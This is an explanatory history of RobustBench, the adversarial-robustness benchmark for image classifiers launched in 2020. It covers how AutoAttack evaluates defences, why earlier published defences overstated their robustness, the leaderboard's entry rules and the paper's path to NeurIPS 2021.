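# How RobustBench Was Founded: The 2020 Adversarial Robustness Benchmark and Its Paper

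## Why claims of robustness could not be trusted before 2020

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs, and it offers a collection of trained models to download. Researchers at the University of Tübingen, EPFL in Lausanne, Princeton and Purdue launched it in October 2020. By then the main machine-learning conferences had accepted dozens of papers on making classifiers robust, and other researchers had shown that many of the proposed methods did not work.

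### What robust accuracy is, and why nobody can measure it exactly

To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers. The classifier gives a score to each of a fixed set of classes, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. Write x for the image, y for its correct class and δ for a change added to the image's numbers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper that announced the benchmark, count δ as a successful attack when two conditions hold:

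- the class that the model predicts for x + δ differs from y;
- δ belongs to Δ, the set of allowed changes.

The altered image x + δ is then an *adversarial example*. Without the second condition, an attacker could succeed by replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a banana, so researchers keep Δ small enough that the correct label stays the same.

The *threat model* consists of the set Δ and what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker.

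Most research uses one of two limits on δ. The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the limit is eight steps on that scale, and a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in the picture by this much at once, raising some and lowering others. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows only about 2.3 steps per value if the change is spread evenly over the picture, but the attacker may instead change a single value by half its range and leave the rest alone.

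*Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly for every δ in Δ. With 17 possible settings for each of 3,072 values, there are too many combinations to try them all, and there is no known shortcut. Croce and colleagues point out that for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Existing exact methods cannot handle networks of a useful size.

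Researchers instead search for adversarial examples. The most popular method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel value. It moves the image a step in the direction that raises the error, moves the result back inside Δ if it falls outside, and repeats. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed search does not prove that the model is robust, because a better search might have succeeded.

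An attack can miss adversarial examples, so its score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly, and adversarial examples exist for 55 of those. Its robust accuracy is 40%. An attack that finds only 35 of the 55 will put it at 60%, and the output won't show that it missed 20. A researcher who tests a new defence with a weak attack can therefore report an inflated score in good faith.

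Simply rescaling a model's scores can weaken an attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how this happens when the attack uses cross-entropy, the usual measure of error. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant leaves every prediction unchanged but pushes the model's confidence close to 100%. The gradient of cross-entropy then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model on which PGD was failing and divided its scores by a constant, after which the same attack began to work.

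Certified methods prove mathematically that no change in Δ can alter the prediction for a given image, so the share of correctly classified images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues left these bounds out of the benchmark because they often fall far below the true figure, especially for models not trained for certification, while the upper bounds from attacks are typically much tighter. Croce and Hein also judged that, for large perturbations on CIFAR-10, models built for certification were not yet competitive with *adversarial training*, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Because the leaderboard relies on upper bounds, any figure on it can fall once someone finds a better attack.

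### How published defences fell

A gradient-based attack needs a gradient that points somewhere useful. Some defences take this away while leaving the boundaries between classes more or less where they were, so the adversarial examples still exist and the attack merely fails to reach them. This is *gradient obfuscation*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which it comes about, each with a remedy for the attacker:

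- The defence contains a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the model as it is but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient.
- The defence is random, so a single gradient reflects a single draw. The attacker averages over many draws.
- The defence runs a long loop of computation before classifying, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on its way back through it. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the loop.

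They then examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on gradient obfuscation. Under each paper's own threat model, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One defence replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). The new attack cut this to 30%, which was lower than the accuracy of adversarial training alone. Another defence randomly resized and padded the image, and its accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The two papers whose claims held up both used forms of adversarial training.

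Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient obfuscation:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss;
- a larger limit does not help the attacker.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers came to use it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) later criticised this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, arguing that a defence can obfuscate its gradients without showing the five signs.

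The more demanding remedy was the *adaptive attack*, an attack designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether the defences had improved as a result.

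They picked thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Each had to have passed peer review and to illustrate a distinct idea. The team published its results for every defence it had initially selected, so the sample was not limited to those that were easy to break. Almost all thirteen papers had included some adaptive testing, but every defence proved much less robust than claimed. The table gives five of the results, all on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ limits.

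| Defence | How it works | Limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
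| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

The defences contributed little to the accuracy that remains in the last two rows. Both models had also undergone adversarial training, and the Mixup model scored 42.5% with the defence switched off. Adversarial training alone gives over 40% on the same kind of network as ME-Net, so adding ME-Net had lowered the accuracy.

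The ensemble-diversity defence shows how existing techniques can lower an upper bound on robustness. The original evaluation used several attacks, but most were closely related and stopped after ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tripled the step size and changed nothing else, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 50 steps cut it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and repeating the attack three times on each image to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, which reduced accuracy to 5%, and then to 0% after a few repeats.

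Even careful evaluations could overstate robustness. One of the thirteen defenses combined a classifier with a set of detectors trained to reject adversarial images, and its evaluation looked so sound that Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to hold. But the attack in that evaluation had a poorly chosen goal, so it used part of its small budget on detectors it didn't need to fool. An attack with a better goal reduced the accuracy of one version of the defense from 55% to 37%.

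*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This was bad news for anyone hoping to build a standard test, but not everyone fully accepted it. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer noted that many of the defences had fallen to a better-tuned PGD and asked how many needed a hand-made attack. Two reviewers brought up AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein had just proposed and that RobustBench would adopt. After the rebuttal, one of the two accepted that adaptive attacks beat AutoAttack in many cases. A fixed test could still expose many overstated claims. Croce and Hein had run theirs on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found nearly all of them less robust than reported, 13 of them by more than 10%.

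### Earlier attempts at a fair comparison

Several groups had already tried to compare defences. Google Brain organised a competition for the 2017 NeurIPS conference in which 107 defences faced attacks written by rival teams. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the winning defence correctly classified 95.3% of the adversarial images on average across all attacks, but only 11.8% under the attack that was most effective against it. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, placed 24th. A real attacker would choose the attack that works, so the official ranking should have used worst-case scores instead of averages. The attackers also could not query the models they were trying to fool.

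The follow-up competition, described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), corrected much of this. It let each attack query a model up to 1,000 times per image, and scored the model by the smallest successful change that any of the five best attacks could find. Croce and colleagues criticized both competitions for their fixed deadlines, 1 October 2017 and 1 November 2018. Each competition could identify the best defences only as of its deadline, and its results went out of date as soon as a better defence appeared.

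DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2019, ran many attacks against many defences. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, found it badly flawed, and the RobustBench paper repeats three of his criticisms. DEEPSEC averaged results over attacks, as if an attacker would choose one at random. It tested defences under threat models they weren't designed for. It also allowed changes to the images that were far too large. The limits on CIFAR-10 were 0.1 and 0.2, three and six times the usual one, and some experiments allowed 0.5 or more, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. Carlini's more basic objection was that DEEPSEC never attacked the defences directly. It generated adversarial examples on undefended models and then reused them against the defended ones.

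The website RobustML collected authors' claims of robustness along with outside attempts to refute them. It ran no attacks of its own and relied on volunteers, but Croce and colleagues found that volunteers contributed too rarely to keep the site up to date.

The most thorough earlier comparison was *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which covered 15 attacks and 16 models, half of them on CIFAR-10 and half on the much larger ImageNet. Croce and colleagues objected that it left out some of the strongest defences and attacks, placed no restrictions on which models could enter, and in a few cases gave a defence a higher score than its own authors had. Leaving out a strong attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In the 2019 comparison, an ensemble-diversity model kept 56.0% accuracy against a one-step attack and 12.2% against an iterative one at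 a perturbation limit of 8/255, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced such a model's accuracy to zero at less than a third of that limit. Dong and colleagues also found that the ranking of defences can change with the limit, which counts against any leaderboard that uses a single fixed one. Of the two best CIFAR-10 defences they tested, one was ahead at a limit of 0.05 and the other at 0.15.

Researchers who invented attacks took a shortcut by testing them on just two well-known adversarially trained models, one from Madry and colleagues and one from Zhang and colleagues. Both models had held up under years of scrutiny, but two is a very small sample, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become tuned to them. On the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the Madry model, the best two attacks were only 0.03 percentage points apart.

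Brendel and colleagues counted 11 papers on adversarial examples in 2014 and 612 in 2017. The launch version of the RobustBench paper put the total at more than 2,000. It argued that a new benchmark was needed because it was often unclear which defences made models more robust and which only made the usual attacks overestimate their robustness.

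## The October 2020 launch: team, test and entry rules

### From a results table to a benchmark

Croce and colleagues say in the RobustBench FAQ that they started from the leaderboard in *AutoAttack*, a code repository that Croce and Hein (2020) created on 17 February 2020. Croce and Hein ranked published defences by their accuracy under a fixed set of four attacks and invited readers to suggest more defences. Croce and colleagues created a separate repository for RobustBench on 19 June 2020 and posted the paper on 19 October. The two leaderboards ran side by side until September 2021, when Croce and Hein stopped updating their CIFAR tables and sent readers to RobustBench.

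The launch version of the paper has seven authors. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein worked in Tübingen, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion at EPFL, Vikash Sehwag and Prateek Mittal at Princeton, and Mung Chiang at Purdue. The Tübingen and EPFL researchers had already written a paper together on Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four components, and Sehwag, Mittal and Chiang had worked together on how models handle inputs outside their known classes. Eric Wong, who had published several defences, advised the team on the benchmark's name. Edoardo Debenedetti of EPFL joined later.

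Some of the organisers were ranking their own models. Sehwag and Mittal had one in the ℓ∞ ranking, and Hein had one in the ℓ2 ranking. Members of the team had also designed all four attacks in the test. The test had no settings to adjust, which at least gave them little room to favour their own entries.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein blamed many poor evaluations on two choices in projected gradient descent (PGD): a fixed step size and cross-entropy as the measure of error. Their version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit, long enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the error. It does the same if the best result has not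 improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. With AutoAttack's budget of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack searches widely at first and then makes smaller and smaller adjustments.

To check the rule, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum (which carries over part of the previous move). With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 ℓ∞ models. Most of the models on which it did worse had obfuscated gradients, where very large steps worked best because they make the search partly random.

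AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two measures of error. One is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct class. Because rescaling a model's scores can defeat it, Croce and Hein added the *difference-of-logits ratio* (DLR), which uses the scores (logits) directly:

DLR = −(c − w) / (s₁ − s₃)

Here c is the score of the correct class, w is the highest score of any wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and becomes positive when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. If a model with three classes gives the correct one a score of 10 and the others 7 and 4, DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 gives −3,000/6,000, which is still −0.5, and adding a constant to every score also leaves DLR unchanged.

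The standard test uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. It replaces w with the target class's score and divides by s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2, where s₄ is the fourth-highest score. With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target ranked third and the model still classified the image correctly, so the attack would have nothing to improve. The attack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. Croce and Hein adopted the targeted form in August 2020, two months before the RobustBench launch. It was stronger than the untargeted form on 35 of the 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models they compared, and on one of them it cut accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%.

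The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and succeeds if that change falls within the limit. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image, and uses this approximation to move towards the boundary. AutoAttack again uses nine targets, because the untargeted version needs gradients for every class at each step, which takes too much memory and time on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes.

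Square Attack, the only black-box attack in the set, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change only if the model's scores move closer to a misclassification. It can query the model up to 5,000 times per image. Obfuscated gradients don't affect it, but it often finds fewer adversarial examples than the gradient-based attacks when a model's gradients are reliable.

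The four attacks run in sequence. The first targets only the images the model classifies correctly, and each later one targets only those on which the previous attacks failed. The model's score is the share of test images left at the end.

In the project's instructions, Croce and colleagues test a model on 50 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Yair Carmon and colleagues had presented the model at NeurIPS 2019. It classifies 46 of the images (92%) correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of those, leaving 27 (54%), and Auto-PGD with DLR breaks one more, leaving 26 (52%). An ordinary PGD attack from another software library had left 29 (58%), so it missed at least three images that can be broken.

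This short run leaves out FAB and Square Attack, so 52% is an upper bound for these 50 images. The model scores 59.53% on the full test, which uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This score is higher despite the stronger test because 50 images are a small sample, in which each image counts for two percentage points.

### What the test found in 2020

In the study that Croce and Hein published at ICML 2020, 48 of the 49 models without a random component scored below their published figures, eight of them by more than 30 percentage points. The exception, a model by Qin and colleagues, scored 52.84% against a published 52.81%. Qin and colleagues had evaluated it with a variant of PGD that used 200 steps and 180 restarts and took much more computation than Croce and Hein's evaluation.

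The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models. The four middle columns give each model's accuracy when each attack runs alone on all the images.

| Defence | Published | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data (Carmon) | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| New training loss, no adversarial training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
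| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-Winners Take All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Each attack does badly on at least one model in this table. On the model with the new training loss, the cross-entropy attack left an accuracy of 89.48%, although adversarial examples existed for every image. Against k-Winners Take All, FAB found no adversarial examples, so its figure of 79.28% is the model's standard accuracy. That defence makes the model's output jump abruptly as the input changes, so gradients are unreliable, and Square Attack did best. DLR was the most dependable of the four. Used alone, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 45 of the 49 models, and it was always less than 12 points behind the best attack, while the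 cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

Combining the attacks also helped when they had similar success rates, because they succeeded on different images. Bilateral adversarial training had 29.10% accuracy under FAB, the strongest single attack, and 26.93% under all four combined.

A standard test should also give consistent results, and parts of AutoAttack are random, including some starting points and the patches in Square Attack. For an appendix to the conference version of their paper, the RobustBench team ran the test with four random seeds on each of four models. The standard deviation was at most 0.018 percentage points. This is little evidence of how close the scores are to true robust accuracy, because a stable test can still miss the same adversarial examples every time.

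On a single V100 graphics processor, the runs took from 1.6 hours, for a small model on 5,000 ImageNet images, to 15.1 hours, for a larger ℓ2 model on CIFAR-10. Less robust models finish sooner because AutoAttack stops testing an image once one attack succeeds on it. These run times were short enough that a university group could test every entry itself.

### The three restrictions

Tramèr and colleagues had argued that a proper evaluation needs an attack designed for the particular defence, which no fixed test can supply. The RobustBench team's answer was to limit the kinds of defence it would test. In their FAQ, Croce and colleagues argue that a standard test can estimate robustness accurately in most cases if the benchmark restricts which models may enter. RobustBench set three conditions:

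- **Non-zero gradients.** The model's gradients with respect to the input must in general not be zero. Without them, three of AutoAttack's four attacks have nothing to follow. Only Square Attack is left, and black-box attacks are often less efficient.
- **A deterministic forward pass.** The same image must always produce the same scores. Against a random model, an adversarial example that works on one run can fail on the next. FAB suffers most, because it stops at or just beyond the boundary between two classes.
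- **No optimization loop at prediction time.** Some defences solve an optimization problem for each image before classifying it, for example by searching for a similar image that a generative model can produce. Computing a gradient through the whole search is difficult or very expensive.

These conditions closely match the three sources of gradient obfuscation that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described in 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break them often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They exempt defences with provable guarantees from this criticism, citing randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Randomized smoothing is still excluded from the leaderboard, because its predictions depend on random noise and entries must be deterministic.

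The case for excluding random models is less clear-cut than the case for excluding those with zero gradients, since AutoAttack has a version for random models. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each step of Auto-PGD, and made Square Attack judge each change by its average effect over 20 runs. In all nine of their tests on random defences, accuracy was below the published figure, and in seven the gap was more than 10 points. For ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, accuracy for the version combined with adversarial training fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. But averaging multiplies the computation needed for each step, and the lower scores may still be too high. A leaderboard that mixed random and deterministic models might have ranked some of the random ones too high because they were harder to attack.

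The conditions may also steer research. A group that wants a place on a well-known leaderboard has a reason to avoid the kinds of defence it excludes, even if some could work. The RobustBench team raised this problem in the appendix to the conference version. It said that it did not want to discourage such research, but that nobody could evaluate robustness reliably without the conditions, and that the field needed reliable evaluation to recognise real advances. It called the conditions unavoidable for a benchmark and said it was working to relax them. The need for reliable evaluation is a good reason to keep the excluded defences out of a common ranking, but researchers still have an incentive to avoid them.

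The entry conditions also don't guarantee an accurate score for the models that meet them. For example, k-Winners Take All formally has usable gradients, and it has no randomness or optimization loop. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% at almost the same perturbation limit with an attack built for it. Croce and Hein got it down to 8.0% on 500 images by giving Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts. They described AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

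### Getting onto the leaderboard

A new entry had to meet the three restrictions and have a public paper, such as a preprint, describing the method. The authors also had to provide a checkpoint, the file holding the trained model's weights, so that others could check the result. If they had not yet released one, they could run AutoAttack themselves and receive a temporary entry marked "unverified". The organisers reserved the right to remove that entry if the authors never released the checkpoint. Unlike RobustML, RobustBench required a standard test for entry.

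With the authors' permission, the team also put many of the checkpoints into the Model Zoo. Even when weights were public, researchers had often found one another's models slow to use, because architectures differed slightly and models required inputs in different formats. The Model Zoo gave them a common interface, so two lines of code could download and load any of them. At launch it held 14 ℓ∞ models, 5 ℓ2 models and one ordinary model for comparison. All were variants of ResNet, a common design for image classifiers.

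The team hoped that people who invented attacks would try them on many of these models instead of the usual two. It also wanted to make it easier to study what else changes when a model becomes robust, such as its performance on blurred or noisy photographs.

### What the first leaderboard showed

RobustBench opened with 34 ℓ∞ models and 6 ℓ2 models, all on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 8/255 and 0.5 respectively. The model by Carmon and colleagues led the ℓ∞ ranking with a robust accuracy of 59.53%. They used an ordinary classifier to label a large set of unlabelled images, then added these images to the data for PGD-based adversarial training.

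All of the top five ℓ∞ models used extra training data in some form. One of the best models without it scored 53.42% and came from Rice and colleagues, who ran standard adversarial training and stopped before the model began to overfit. The team concluded that adversarial training and extra data accounted for most of the success at the top of the leaderboard, and that the other changes to the training method that many papers had proposed tended to bring smaller gains.

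The ranking could not show which training method was best, because the entries also differed in data and network size. Some entries also had aims besides robustness. Sehwag and colleagues wanted networks that were compact as well as robust, and Wong and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. The model from Wong's group scored 43.21%, far below the leader, but it was designed to train quickly, so its low rank does not mean that the idea failed.

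The launch version also compared the measured scores with the published ones and found that several papers had greatly overstated their models' robustness. An extreme case appears in the older leaderboard that Croce and Hein kept. A model by Jin and Rinard had the highest published score in that leaderboard's final CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table, 71.22%, but it scored 1.35% under AutoAttack and ranked 42nd out of 44.

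Robust models were also less accurate on unaltered images. The ordinary model in the Model Zoo had a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. Carmon and colleagues' model classified 89.69% of unaltered images correctly and did better than its closest rivals on both measures. Extra data narrowed the gap, but no model with good ℓ∞ robustness had closed it.

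## From preprint to the NeurIPS 2021 paper

### A year of additions

At launch, RobustBench ranked 40 models on one dataset. Over the next year, the team added two datasets and a new kind of leaderboard, and rewrote the paper three times. The Model Zoo counts for the first two versions include one ordinary model, kept for comparison.

| Version | Date | Leaderboard entries | Model Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|
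| Launch version | 19 October 2020 | 40 (34 ℓ∞, 6 ℓ2) | 20 |
| ICLR workshop paper | May 2021 | 62 (46 ℓ∞, 9 ℓ2, 7 corruptions) | 31 |
| June 2021 version | 12 June 2021 | more than 90 | more than 60 |
| Conference version | 31 October 2021 | more than 120 | more than 80 |

By the last version, RobustBench had seven leaderboards. CIFAR-10 had three, for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions. ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, each had two, for ℓ∞ attacks and common corruptions.

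Common corruptions are image damage not caused by an attacker, such as noise, blur or fog. The launch version of the paper already included tests of robust models on such images, and the workshop paper added a leaderboard for them. A model's score is its average accuracy over 15 types of damage at five levels of severity. This score is exact because it doesn't require a search for the worst case, whereas accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. An existing corruption benchmark covered only ImageNet and one network design, so Croce and colleagues started with CIFAR-10.

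The workshop on security and safety in machine learning took place online on 7 May 2021. In its *Call for Papers* (2021), ICLR limited submissions to four pages plus references and appendices and said there would be no official proceedings, so the team could publish a longer version elsewhere. ICLR (2021) lists RobustBench as the winner of the $500 Best Paper Honorable Mention, and Croce and colleagues also presented it as a contributed talk.

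Edoardo Debenedetti joined the author list with the workshop paper. By June, Debenedetti was one of the paper's four equal first authors, with Croce, Andriushchenko and Sehwag.

### Two rounds at NeurIPS

In 2021 NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. The main conference reviewed papers mostly for advances in algorithms, and its anonymous submissions did not suit public datasets or leaderboards. In the new track, NeurIPS (2021) let authors submit under their own names and made papers and reviews public during the review phase. The track had two rounds, with deadlines on 7 June and 27 August. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, reported that the track accepted 174 of 484 submissions (36%) over both rounds. They estimated that a fifth of the accepted papers introduced benchmarks and a quarter introduced both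 a benchmark and a dataset.

RobustBench probably went through both review rounds. The June 2021 version went online five days after the first deadline, but the paper is missing from the list of first-round acceptances that Vanschoren, Xenochristou and Yeung (2021) published that summer in *Updates on the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*. The proceedings place it in the second round. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank the reviewers of both rounds for helping them treat standardized and adaptive attacks in a more balanced way. Under the track's rules, a resubmitted paper went to new reviewers, and its authors had to explain in writing how they had addressed every first-round issue.

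### A larger role for adaptive attacks

The changes in the text fit that acknowledgement. In the workshop paper, Croce and colleagues describe their evaluation as a fixed set of attacks, "optionally extended by adaptive ones", and expect outside evaluations to complement the standard test "in some exceptional cases". The conference version moves the invitation for outside evaluations into the abstract and explains that they are meant to keep new defences from becoming overadapted to AutoAttack.

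This could happen without dishonesty. If a group trains twenty versions of a model and submits the one with the best AutoAttack score, it will tend to pick a version that happens to resist AutoAttack's four attacks. The score would then overstate the model's robustness to other attacks, and only testing with a different attack could reveal this.

The leaderboard gained a column for the *best known robust accuracy*, the lowest figure from any evaluation of a model, including AutoAttack. Two DeepMind papers, by Gowal and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues, had combined AutoAttack with the MultiTargeted attack, and Croce and colleagues note that this sometimes gave slightly lower scores. The differences were tiny for models built on ordinary adversarial training. One of the Gowal models is listed at 62.76% in the conference version's ranking, while four runs of AutoAttack alone averaged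 62.82%.

The three restrictions on entries stayed, but the team now described them in the abstract as "possibly loosened in the future". The team promised to lift some restrictions if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. They would also replace AutoAttack with any new attack that needed no tuning and gave consistently lower scores over a wide set of models with a similar amount of computation.

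An appendix on broader impact added two cautions. A high rank does not make a model safe to deploy, because attacks in the physical world are usually more complicated than small changes to pixel values, and the artificial corruptions may differ from real ones. Progress on robustness could also weaken tools that use adversarial examples for good purposes. The paper's example is Fawkes, which alters people's photographs to protect them from unauthorized face recognition.

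### The warning flag

The conference version also introduced an automatic warning for scores that may be too high. Square Attack, a black-box attack, runs last in AutoAttack, so any image it breaks is one that all three gradient-based attacks missed despite having full access to the model. A few such images are normal, but a large number suggests that the gradients are misleading. Athalye and colleagues had already listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a sign of gradient obfuscation.

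The software raises the flag when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, which is more than 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The team then runs more attacks of its own and asks other researchers to contribute theirs.

The paper's example is the k-Winners Take All model by Xiao and colleagues. AutoAttack had cut the model's robust accuracy from a claimed 52.4% to 18.50%, and Square Attack alone accounted for more than ten points of the drop, about fifty times the threshold. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack 30 times on each image instead of once. Because the attack is random, each restart is another chance to find an adversarial example, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. The ranking in the conference version gives 7.15%.

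The team pointed out that AutoAttack had not failed completely, since it had already exposed most of the overstatement. But the flag only marks a score as doubtful, without measuring how far off it is. Even with 30 restarts, the score in this case stayed well above the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues had reached with an attack built for the defence. A model that resists both Square Attack and the gradient-based attacks would not trigger the flag.

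### ImageNet and the cost of upkeep

Unlike CIFAR-10, ImageNet required the team to choose a subset of images for testing. Its validation set, which researchers usually treat as the test set, has 50,000 images, too many to run a computationally demanding attack on each one. The team drew 5,000 at random, used the same selection for every model and published the image numbers. For a model with a robust accuracy of 50%, a sample of this size gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because all models are tested on the same images.

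ImageNet models also differ in how they crop and resize photographs. An attacker can change more values when a network takes larger inputs, so attacks on different models are not fully comparable. The team treated resolution as a design choice, like the network's architecture, and set the same ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for every model. It also found that using different versions of PyTorch could shift a model's standard accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images out of 5,000. The team suspected that small differences in the resizing code were the cause, and kept the software versions fixed.

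For the new track, NeurIPS required datasets to come with a plan for hosting, licensing and maintenance, and benchmarks to have easily reproducible results. RobustBench supplied both. GitHub hosted the website and the code for free. The models took up about 24 GB on Google Drive, within a 100 GB plan that cost 2 dollars a month. The evaluations ran on servers that the research groups already had, so the authors counted them as no extra cost, although testing one CIFAR-10 model could take half a day on a graphics processor. Most models had the permissive MIT licence, but some had stricter terms, including a ban on commercial use.

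### What else changes when a model becomes robust

In the launch version, the team used the Model Zoo to study how robust training affects models' performance on unfamiliar kinds of images and their ability to recognise images that belong to none of the known classes. They listed calibration, privacy and fairness as subjects for later work. The conference version covered all three and added smoothness and the transfer of attacks from one model to another.

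The comparisons use a few dozen CIFAR-10 models that other groups had trained for their own purposes. The models differ in size, training data and method all at once, and they are not independent, since the top eight in the ℓ∞ ranking came from only three papers. Trends across these models are correlations and cannot establish that robustness itself is the cause.

**Accuracy on unaltered images.** At launch, every model with good ℓ∞ robustness had lost some standard accuracy as a result. The best ℓ2 model of 2021 was more accurate than the ordinary model on unaltered images (95.74% against 94.78%) and kept 82.32% accuracy under attack. However, it was a much larger network and had used extra training data, so the comparison does not show that models can gain ℓ2 robustness without losing standard accuracy.

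The team tested the models under distribution shift, using images that differ systematically from the training set. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set, CINIC-10 draws on another source of images, and CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted copies of the original test images. Robust models had lower standard accuracy than the ordinary model on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, as they did on CIFAR-10 itself, but most of them had higher accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Models that resisted attacks well on CIFAR-10 also tended to resist them well on the other three sets.

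The corruption ranking allows a closer comparison because Gowal and colleagues had trained the same large network against both kinds of attack. With extra data, the ℓ2 version scored 87.68% on corrupted images and the ℓ∞ version scored 81.84%. Without extra data, they scored 84.90% and 76.37%. The ordinary model, a smaller network, scored 73.46%. Training against ℓ2 attacks therefore seems to help more with corruptions than training against ℓ∞ attacks, at least at the limits that RobustBench uses. AugMix, a method that mixes several altered copies of each training image, did better than both, scoring 89.09% without extra data.

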